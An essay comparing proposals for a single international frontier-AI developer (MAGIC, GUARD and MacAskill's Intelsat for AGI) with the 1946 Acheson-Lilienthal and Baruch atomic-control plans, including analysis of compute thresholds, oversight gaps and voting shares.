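# Proposals for a Single International Developer of Frontier AI with Exclusive Rights

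## What an exclusive international AI developer is, and its 1946 atomic precedent

An exclusive international AI developer is a proposed organisation of states that alone could lawfully build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It would develop advanced AI on its members' behalf, and the members would forbid everyone else, including companies and their own ministries, from doing the same work. The work that only this organisation may do is its reserved frontier. Nobody has created such an organisation, but a few designs exist. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), for example, proposes one secure laboratory and a moratorium on comparable work everywhere else. Governments have come closer to combining joint development with a ban for other technologies. The Enterprise, the mining arm of the International Seabed Authority, is a partial precedent,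 and the closest is a plan for atomic energy that the United States put to the United Nations in 1946.

The proposal depends on both a shared laboratory and a ban on rival developers. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has no such ban. Its member states pay jointly for the Large Hadron Collider, and any of them may build a rival machine if it can find the money. Hausenloy and colleagues reasonably cite CERN as a place that keeps control of a technology by concentrating the equipment, but expense deters rivals there, whereas an exclusive AI developer would rely on law to exclude them.

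The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in plants that states and companies run, but does not run a nuclear industry of its own. An "IAEA for AI" would have a similar job, visiting data centres or testing finished models. A ban with no exempt developer would forbid the largest AI projects to everyone, including an international laboratory. The Soviet Union proposed an equivalent ban on atomic weapons in June 1946, in a text that the United Nations catalogues as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946).

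### Training runs, compute and the frontier

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run sets these weights. Software gives the model a batch of text or other data, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the model has processed trillions of words or word fragments. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the run is its training compute.

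For the usual kind of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate that total. They multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the data, then multiply the result by six. Passing one fragment through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

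A training run that large is hard to hide because it needs so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on such work, so a single chip would need more than 4,700 years. Twenty thousand of them would finish in about three months. But those chips have to exchange results constantly, so it helps to put them close together, where they fill a large building and draw tens of megawatts of power. Hausenloy and colleagues add that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already track the size of the runs on their machines. They also quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a leading model. That was in 2023, and they expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper and investment increased.

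"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of producing their successors. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as an example of the largest systems then in existence. As of October 2026, GPT-4 is several generations old, and the frontier consists of systems, most of them from a handful of companies, that carry out long stretches of programming and research work with limited supervision. Because the term covers different systems over time, every design for an exclusive developer needs a legal boundary that a court could apply, and the usual candidate is an amount of training compute.

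### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The atomic plan grew out of a declaration by the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. They declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and that no adequate military defence against them existed. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose controls. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

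The United States needed a position to take to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Five consultants wrote one for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. David Lilienthal led the consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal on 16 March.

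Barnard and colleagues first considered outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors, but unanimously rejected the idea. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make bombs. A state that mines and enriches uranium for peaceful purposes is therefore always part of the way to a weapon, and its neighbours have only its word that it will stop. If they doubt that word, they have a reason to begin secret programmes of their own.

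Inspectors could not break this cycle. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive isotope of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank as well as check the instruments, and few able scientists would want such a job. Worse, inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they inspected and would not know to look for new processes.

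Barnard and colleagues instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run every uranium mine and own every refinery and every plant that made explosive material. It would be illegal for anyone else to carry out these operations. A uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation whatever its operator intended, so nobody would have to judge its purpose. In their words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." They conceded that some risk of hidden work remained, but they thought the full series of operations from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

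The Authority would monopolise only dangerous activities, which Barnard and colleagues defined as those that helped to solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, making plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. The monopoly therefore covered uranium prospecting, mining and refining, as well as enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. Small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine stayed open to nations and private firms, as did certain power reactors under light supervision. These power reactors would burn "denatured" fuel, which contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues guessed that a government that diverted this fuel might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

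The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a monopoly no bigger than security required. It warned that a complete one "would be hard to live under" and could lose the plan its public support. Even so, the Authority would have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power, because for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, the dangerous plant that made its fuel, which the Authority would run, would generate about one more.

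The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move as new discoveries made safe work dangerous or dangerous work safe. They gave the Authority the task of tracking these changes and therefore wanted it to do its own research on atomic explosives, since only the best-informed organisation in the field could tell where the line belonged. The report's main reason for having a developer at all is that a regulator that builds nothing loses the knowledge it needs to regulate. This argument is separate from the one about detection.

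The remaining worry was that a country could seize the plants on its soil, because the Authority would have no army able to defend them. Barnard and colleagues proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs. The seizure would be impossible to miss, and it would take a year or more to yield enough weapons to affect a war.

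### Baruch's additions and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and its licensing of other work. He loosened the demand for ownership to "managerial control or ownership" and let the treatment of mines depend on local conditions. He also said that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, an early sign, after three months, that the line between dangerous and safe work was not firm.

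Baruch's main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for holding or using a bomb, holding or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block a penalty, and Baruch said there must be no veto over penalties for atomic violations. He argued that a nation that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

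Unlike Baruch, the consultants relied for enforcement on clear warning and the time it would give to respond. They had even suggested the Security Council, with its veto intact, as a possible overseer of the Authority. A Los Alamos National Laboratory history describes their version as resting on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Delegates applauded Baruch's speech but then, according to Time's contemporary report *International Faces to the Sun*, criticised its veto clause among themselves as "unrealistic".

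Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. It would hand over its knowledge in steps along the way.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the draft convention. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled home that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed. A US government summary in the ICAAD archive gives the deadline for destruction as three months after ratification. The delegates now had proposals for both an exclusive developer and a universal ban, with opposite timetables. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans wanted agreement on control before reducing their arsenal, and the Soviets wanted the bomb banned before serious talks on anything else.

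In September the commission's scientific committee unanimously agreed that it had no basis for supposing that effective control was technologically unfeasible. Its Soviet member added the reservation that the committee had worked from limited and incomplete information.

On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report built on the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The disagreement was wider than Kihss (1946) suggested in *1946*, a reprint of his dispatch to the New York Herald Tribune, which called the veto over punishments the only major point of difference. The Soviet delegate had stayed out of the committee's discussion of the draft, and on the day of the vote he was still asking to go through the American proposals item by item and to start at once on a separate treaty banning the bomb. Gromyko had, however, made a real concession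 by accepting that inspectors could take their day-to-day decisions by majority. The American summary omits this concession and describes Moscow as insisting on a veto over any control system.

The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blogger's history, covers events up to the founding of the much weaker IAEA in 1957.

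### Why the plan failed

The standard explanation for the 1946 plan's failure is that neither side would give up what protected it. OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, says the Americans were unwilling to give up their bombs without adequate controls while their army was demobilising and Soviet troops were in Europe, and the Soviets were unwilling to give up the veto. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, draws the general lesson that states resist surrendering sovereignty even when everyone would gain.

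Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, argues that decisions would be made by majority vote and that the United States controlled the majority. The vote of 30 December tends to support this, since only Poland sided with the Soviet Union. Without a veto, the Soviet government could not have stopped the other ten states from finding it in violation.

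Soviet documents cast doubt on the assumption in both of these accounts that the two governments wanted an agreement but could not settle its terms. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces papers showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was "possible or desirable". Most of the papers concern the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, so they are better evidence of how Moscow handled the final stage of the talks than of what it might have accepted in June.

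Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reach a similar verdict about the whole period from 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes of control can win broad support, but the support may be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

This last reading is the most persuasive, though it can't be tested. The Soviet Union was racing to build its own bomb throughout the talks, and the United States kept adding to its stockpile. A better veto clause would not have done much, because any serious punishment of a great power would have risked war regardless of the voting rules.

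### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The two arguments for an Authority apply fairly well to AI. If companies may train large models for approved purposes, an inspector must find out what each model can do and what its owner wants it for. Under a monopoly, any very large training run elsewhere is a breach, whoever runs it. The argument from knowledge also applies, since AI methods change at least as fast as atomic ones did and a regulator with no laboratory would struggle to keep up. The dispute over the order of steps would recur too, because whichever country led in AI would want working controls before it gave up its lead, and its rivals would want the lead gone first.

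The first problem with the atomic precedent is that it depended on uranium being indispensable to bombs. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that if bombs could be made from clay or iron the problem would be "vastly more difficult". Uranium also occurred in rich deposits in few places and had little other commercial use. Owning it at the mine was conceivable because so few governments held the mines. In his letter *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945), the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of output from the producing countries.

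The consultants had judged that nobody could reproduce the sun's fusion of light elements on Earth for the foreseeable future. But a few years later, a comparison of weapons printed for the US Congress noted that the hydrogen bomb's raw materials, hydrogen and lithium, were abundant and reasonably cheap. Uranium remained important because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and a 1950 review for the US State Department still found no basis other than uranium or thorium for releasing atomic energy on a large scale.

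Computing power is the closest thing AI has to uranium. Hausenloy and colleagues base their proposed moratorium on it because chips are physical, detectable and necessary to every kind of AI. But chips are harder to monitor than uranium. A building full of AI chips usually has an innocent purpose, which a uranium mine in 1946 almost never did, because companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions. An inspector who finds the building must still learn what the chips are computing.

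Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a given bomb design, but the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and propose lowering the compute limit over time. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under the ban.

Algorithms, unlike mines, cannot be owned, because they are ideas and researchers take them along when they change jobs. Trained weights are a file, so a thief who copies a finished model can run it the same day if he has the chips. A government that seized one of the Authority's plants would have needed a year or more to turn it into a useful arsenal.

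The consultants wanted the Authority to exchange staff and findings freely with outside laboratories, partly because open contact would reveal what others were doing. Hausenloy and colleagues instead want scientists' work compartmentalized, machines kept off the internet, and leakers imprisoned. This secrecy would make it much harder for member states to see what the body was doing, whereas the consultants had counted on member states being "thoroughly informed at all times".

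## A single secure laboratory: the MAGIC and GUARD proposals

The case for MAGIC begins with an objection to some of the governance proposals of 2023, which relied on auditors to test a model after a company had finished training it. Hausenloy and colleagues think that is too late, because an advanced system may improve rapidly during training and already be dangerous when the auditor first sees it. They point out that regulators do not wait for somebody to engineer a biological weapon before controlling it. They want people to watch each training run and be able to abort it if dangerous abilities appear.

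This is a good argument for supervising training but not for a monopoly, since a government inspector stationed in a company's data centre could also watch a training run and stop it. Two other points in the paper better explain why it proposes a single laboratory.

One argument for exclusive rights is commercial. Hausenloy and colleagues hope to replace today's large models, which critics call black boxes because engineers cannot follow what happens inside them, with designs whose limits are known in advance. They mention "cognitive emulation", which would imitate the steps of human reasoning, and the "open agency" model, which separates a system's knowledge of the world from the parts that plan and act. They concede that neither could compete with a black box that uses more compute. Rivals would overtake a company that adopted one, because of the competitive disadvantage that researchers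 call a safety tax. A legal ban on black boxes would remove the rivals' advantage. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to the phase-out of leaded petrol. Unleaded fuel was the weaker product until governments phased out the leaded kind, and it then improved until it was better. The comparison is slightly too favourable to their position, because unleaded petrol was already running in cars, whereas they admit to having little empirical evidence for the safer designs.

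Safety research can also be dangerous itself. Suppose MAGIC finds a way to get the same ability out of a much smaller black box. Anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models might get far more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting each result before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. A closed laboratory is meant to limit this risk, which a ban on large training runs does not address.

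### What MAGIC would build, and in what order

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Its exclusive rights would cover only advanced general-purpose systems, so companies could keep working on narrow ones, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud. Outside researchers could still work on safety problems, including how to interpret a model's internal workings and how to prove limits on its behaviour. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would also lend out computing power through a "compute bank", which people would use remotely and MAGIC would monitor. Because the laboratory itself would be cut off from the internet, the bank would presumably need separate machines.

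The research would start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. MAGIC's staff would alter the design to make it easier to interpret and bound, rather than train a bigger successor. They would first aim for a "provably safe" system as capable as existing models. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable versions. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

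MAGIC's first products would be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for medical breakthroughs, including a cure for cancer. MAGIC would check each result for safety risks before releasing it. General-purpose systems would come later, once the staff judged them safe enough, and could then take over a large share of the economic work that people do now.

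The plan requires advanced AI to be "provably" safe, but nobody yet knows how to prove this. In *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), Miotti himself lists evidence a developer might offer, such as a convincing case that a system cannot deceive people on its own, but admits that AI experts do not know how to show safety of this sort. MAGIC could therefore spend years on its first goal, as the plan allows. But its members would be paying for the world's only advanced laboratory and getting no advanced AI from it, so they would have good reason to ask for a looser definition of proof. Hausenloy and colleagues leave the decision to stop with MAGIC, which would itself be under this pressure.

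Delay also makes the first goal harder. A laboratory founded in 2023 had to match GPT-4, but one founded today would have to match systems several generations more capable, using designs that nobody has tested at scale. Those systems will keep improving until the moratorium takes effect.

### Security against membership

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. They cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It is a poor example because, although the project hid its purpose from the American public, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Governments would also be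 the most likely to steal MAGIC's secrets, and some of them would be members with staff inside the laboratory.

Powerful states such as the United States and China could launch the project with a first group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that every other country could join. For a country with no AI industry, membership would bring a share of the results and some influence over a technology that a few foreign companies now control. Scientific findings cost almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could give them to all members equally. Profits would be harder to share. Hausenloy and colleagues say that members must divide the profits from general-purpose systems equitably, but they do not say whether a country's share would depend on its population, contribution or need.

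The MAGIC proposal acknowledges a tension between admitting everyone and keeping secrets. It would let many countries join the moratorium but admit few people to the research. Scientists would be chosen by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, national representation. The proposal predicts that excluded countries would join anyway for the economic benefits and the added safety. That is a lot to ask of those countries, which would give up the right to build advanced AI and then have to trust that a closed laboratory was not favouring the states whose citizens worked there.

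Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that a single laboratory might be inefficient and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they accept that this would be harder to secure and control. Spreading the work out would protect it less well than it would have protected the atomic plants of the 1946 plan, because a government that seized one plant would not have got the others, whereas a spy could copy the best model's weights from a single laboratory.

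Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not cover the political feasibility of a moratorium or the legislation needed to enforce it. They sketch a plausible route in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria, turn them into a treaty and then found MAGIC. This route would include a period in which nobody, including MAGIC, could lawfully build advanced AI. The paper also has no voting rules, budget or procedure for choosing a director. It presents MAGIC as one possible scenario, compatible with other institutions such as an international auditor.

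The proposals' main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It shows that governments can agree to restrict a profitable technology, although in that case industry could switch to substitutes. The treaty is better evidence for the moratorium than for the laboratory, because it did not make one organisation the world's only lawful producer of those chemicals.

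### Developer, regulator and emergency service

Miotti's *Taking control*, dated 2025 but addressed to Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives MAGIC much more to do. Besides doing its own research, MAGIC would set the compute limit for everyone else, revise it as algorithms improved, decide how much risk companies under that limit could take, and certify the national regulators that supervised them.

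It would also run an emergency service. Officials would monitor AI development for signs of catastrophe and alert MAGIC and one another if they saw any. They would then use what Miotti calls a kill switch, mostly a set of arrangements for quickly reaching AI developers and cloud companies and making them stop a training run or withdraw a model. Regulators would rehearse this regularly. In one drill, a government would imagine that users had found a way to make ChatGPT carry out dangerous cyberattacks, contact OpenAI and have the service taken offline for a few minutes.

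A respectable argument supports the combination. MAGIC's scientists would be the first to know that a new method had made a given amount of compute more dangerous, and they could lower the limit the same month. The same argument led the consultants of 1946 to give their Authority its own research on explosives.

But MAGIC would also have a stake in where the limit is set. A lower limit would put more work under its monopoly, send it more of the world's researchers and remove competitors, while the companies shut out would bear the losses. Miotti treats the choice as a technical one with two possible errors, but he reverses their effects. He writes that a limit set too low would let others develop AGI outside MAGIC, when that would be the result of setting it too high. He does not consider that MAGIC, which would choose the limit, might prefer one error to the other. Member governments with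 large AI industries could push to keep the limit too high. Neither the companies nor the smaller members would have anywhere to appeal.

The conflict is worse for MAGIC's own models. Miotti devotes a section of the paper to attacking responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which AI companies test their own systems and decide whether to continue. He objects that these policies let a company choose how much risk to run, with no outsider to enforce its commitments. Much of this objection would also apply to MAGIC. A company would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe, but MAGIC could proceed once its own researchers and "world leaders" found the evidence compelling. The leaders would provide some check, but Miotti gives them no voting procedure, and without independent testers they would rely on the laboratory for most of what they knew about it.

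The emergency service has a similar gap. If the moratorium worked, MAGIC would house the world's most capable and least understood system, so a serious accident would be most likely there. The staff responsible for raising the alarm would have to raise it about their colleagues' work and a project their organisation existed to carry out.

The United States made the same mistake with nuclear power. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. Licensing went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose numerical risk limits Miotti recommends as a model for AI.

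A similar split would be possible here. One international agency would set the compute limit, inspect the laboratory and control the kill switch, and the laboratory would have to convince it before each larger training run, as a company must convince its regulator. The agency could borrow MAGIC's scientists to keep its knowledge current. Miotti's own *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves room for this split. It proposes a ban above an agreed amount of compute and negotiations on an agency to enforce it, and its summary of the treaty's provisions includes no laboratory. Separation would make secrets harder to keep, since every outside inspector is another person who could leak. That risk seems worth taking, because without inspectors the members could not find out whether the only organisation exempt from the ban was being careful.

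### From Hogarth's Island to GUARD

The idea of one closed laboratory predates MAGIC by some months. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, described "the Island" in a Financial Times essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". The Island would be a highly secure, isolated facility for the most advanced work, and all rival attempts would be illegal. In a passage that Miotti quotes, Hogarth objected to a few private companies making decisions that could affect every life on Earth without democratic oversight. Miotti endorses Hogarth's call to slow the race and presents MAGIC as the way to get that oversight, which in his design would come from governments. He proposes no role for parliaments or voters.

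Miotti also set out a schedule. One major country would cap training compute, a draft treaty would go to a second summit within six months of the British summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within twelve months. That deadline passed in November 2024 with no such treaty.

By then he had helped to produce a longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes an international laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions, including GUARD, and an oversight system strong enough to survive rivalry between states and attempts at secret development. The emphasis moves to building only in Phase 2, which aims for "transformative AI under human control".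 The plan's executive summary describes these aims but not how GUARD would be governed.

The largest change from MAGIC is a limit on how capable any AI system could be. Hausenloy and colleagues set no such limit and would let their laboratory build increasingly capable general systems as long as each proved safe. Miotti describes his limit in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). He wants AI that serves as a tool for economic growth and science, and says explicitly that this does not mean superintelligence. He still expects enormous change, with machines doing most of today's work within the 20 years.

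He acknowledges that the 20-year figure is partly a device to make planners ask whether each measure would hold for that long. The period also gives governments, which move slowly, time to create new institutions, agree on them internationally and fund the science that safe AI needs. He thinks superintelligence might arrive within 3 to 15 years without intervention, so the prohibition would have to begin well before the institutions were ready.

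The plan also addresses the difficulty of measuring intelligence, which MAGIC's first step skips over. Miotti says in the Future of Life Institute interview that nobody has a unit for intelligence, and he compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers. Researchers can predict that a model trained with ten times the compute will be better, but not whether it will be able to program at a human level or persuade people. Phase 2 therefore includes developing a science of measuring intelligence. This is a sensible place to start, since a claim that a system is provably safe means little if nobody knows what the system can do. But the ceiling depends on the same measurements, and until they exist, a laboratory that is allowed to build transformative AI but not superintelligence cannot reliably tell how close it is to the limit. Miotti calls compute the best available proxy but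 warns against relying on it alone.

*A Narrow Path* would also restrict the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems, on the ground that such improvement could run out of control. A commenter on the plan's announcement argued that this rule would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The rule would slow GUARD's research if it applied to the laboratory, and if it did not, GUARD could use one of the methods that the plan considers most dangerous.

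Both laboratories face an objection from *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong. It argues that the kind of joint laboratory governments might actually fund would be a new competitor trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. The kind that would help, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, is probably unrealistic. The essay recommends a treaty that bans specified dangerous work now, followed by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. MAGIC is clearly the second kind of laboratory. The objection to its feasibility is fair, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not answer it because they set feasibility aside. The objection has less force against *A Narrow Path*, which also puts prohibition and oversight first and postpones building transformative AI until they are in place. Governments could adopt the plan's prohibition and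 oversight system without GUARD and still have most of what the essay recommends.

| | MAGIC | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sole developer of advanced general-purpose AI. In *Taking control* it also sets the compute limits, certifies regulators and responds to emergencies. | International laboratory of a plan for transformative AI under human control, with superintelligence prevented for at least 20 years. |
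| Site | One isolated facility in a neutral country, with Singapore as an example. The fallback is a network of fewer than ten laboratories. | The plan's executive summary names no site. |
| Outputs | Narrow scientific systems first, then general-purpose systems if the staff judge them safe. | The plan aims for a science of measuring intelligence, methods for designing safe systems, and transformative AI used as a tool. |
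| Oversight | Member states, with no voting rules. In *Taking control*, researchers and world leaders decide when to proceed. | The plan calls for an international oversight system in Phase 1. Its summary does not define GUARD's relation to that system. |
| Benefit sharing | Scientific results go to all members. Members divide economic gains "equitably", with no formula. | The plan intends its international system to benefit all participants. Its summary contains no formula. |

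## Shared ownership with contracted companies: Intelsat for AGI and the allied partnership

The MAGIC proposal has no voting rules and no formula for dividing profits. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, supplies both by designing the developer much like a company, with governments as its main shareholders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the plan, which he calls Intelsat for AGI after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

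MacAskill calls the text a work in progress and says he does not plan to continue this line of research. He expects many details to be wrong, but hopes that making them concrete will make them easier to criticise. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven research would speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

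### Founders, investors and contractors

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose companies make essential equipment or parts for the chip industry. MacAskill proposes that a few of the smaller democracies first form a coalition to bargain with the United States, and invite everyone else once they have a deal. He admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from deciding everything.

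Taiwan is not among the founders, although the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later, though China may never do so. He assumes that the United States would refuse China as a founder, but China could still buy shares. He suggests that Taiwan could also buy shares, under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

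Founders would invest and receive profits in proportion to their shares. Companies and other states could also buy shares. MacAskill includes companies partly to raise more capital and partly to make the plan acceptable to business. The project would then pay one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would own the resulting models.

Contracting avoids the late start that *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts for joint laboratories, but it would make governments dependent on the contractor. The project would own the models, but the contractor's staff would know how to make them, so a contractor that had trained the last three generations would be hard to replace. Companies that lost the competition for the contract would have to stop developing frontier models or work for the winner.

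### Why a short monopoly

MacAskill wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly because he is worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. A developer with a clear lead could slow down at that point without a close rival overtaking it. Forethought's article describes the ability to pause for even a few months as potentially "hugely valuable". By then the project could also use large numbers of AI systems as safety researchers, so a month of delay would allow more safety research than it would today.

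A monopoly would also make it easier to guard the model weights and to ban especially dangerous uses. MacAskill would accept a de facto monopoly. To get it, he would have the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If current trends continue, he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so governments would have to start soon to outspend the companies by that much.

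The larger runs would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. This exchange is risky because the acceleration would be certain, while a pause would depend on whoever was in charge.

His other main aim is to prevent any single country, including the United States, from controlling superintelligence. A companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, explains why this depends on the project's constitution. It suggests that the governing board would by default have the final say over how the AI systems behave, and that after a large enough intelligence explosion those systems could make the project more powerful than any state. A majority on this board would therefore carry far more power than a majority on the board of a satellite operator.

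### Counting the votes

MacAskill's compromise would give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core of the plan because it makes American consent more likely and keeps the project from stalling in committee.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, those that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from aggression against members. Half of that 10% would be split equally among these countries and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

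Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would always have. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. These include when to deploy a model or release its weights, and the central parts of its "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave.

Whether the United States could reach two-thirds alone depends on who buys the 23%, because shares that companies buy don't count in the vote. It also depends on whether the 10% carries votes, which MacAskill leaves unclear.

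| Buyers of the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | Total votes | US share of votes | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |

Unsold shares carry no votes, so the United States would start with a two-thirds supermajority and lose it only if enough governments invested. Its 52 votes are exactly two-thirds of 78, so it would lose the supermajority once the total passed 78. For that to happen, states would have to buy more than one of the 23 percentage points if the 10% carries votes, and more than 11 if it does not.

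The draft treaty attached to the article suggests that the 10% would not vote, since it lists influence over decisions among the benefits reserved for members. In that case, companies could buy just over half of the shares on sale and leave the United States in sole control of major decisions.

These calculations assume that "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the votes in existence. If the treaty counted companies' silent shares in the total, 52 votes would never be enough, and sales to companies would help the other founders. With all 23 points in company hands, the United States and the countries in good standing would have 62 of the 67 votes they needed, so any major decision would require support from another founder. The treaty could settle which rule applies in one sentence, and governments should insist on that sentence before paying.

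Together, the founders hold 67% of the equity, slightly more than two-thirds, which puts them in a much stronger position than anyone else. Even if other states bought the entire 23% on sale and the remaining 10% voted, the non-founders together would have 33% of the votes, just too few to block a decision. China, for example, could buy all 23% and still be outvoted whenever the founders agreed.

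The original Intelsat had a better voting rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus 12.5% from other members, so it always needed some of their support, however the shares changed. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

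Intelsat for AGI could copy this by requiring the American votes plus a fixed share from other states. That would close the gap created by sales to companies while leaving the United States with a veto.

### The summary and the draft treaty

Under the summary of MacAskill's plan, a major decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes, which would make much of this arithmetic less important. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five partners however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision.

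The draft treaty drops the founders' rule and keeps only the required vote share. If companies had bought most of the shares, the United States could act without any of the other eight founders. If states had bought most of them, it could still bypass the other founders by getting the remaining votes it needed from a few large investors, such as the Gulf monarchies.

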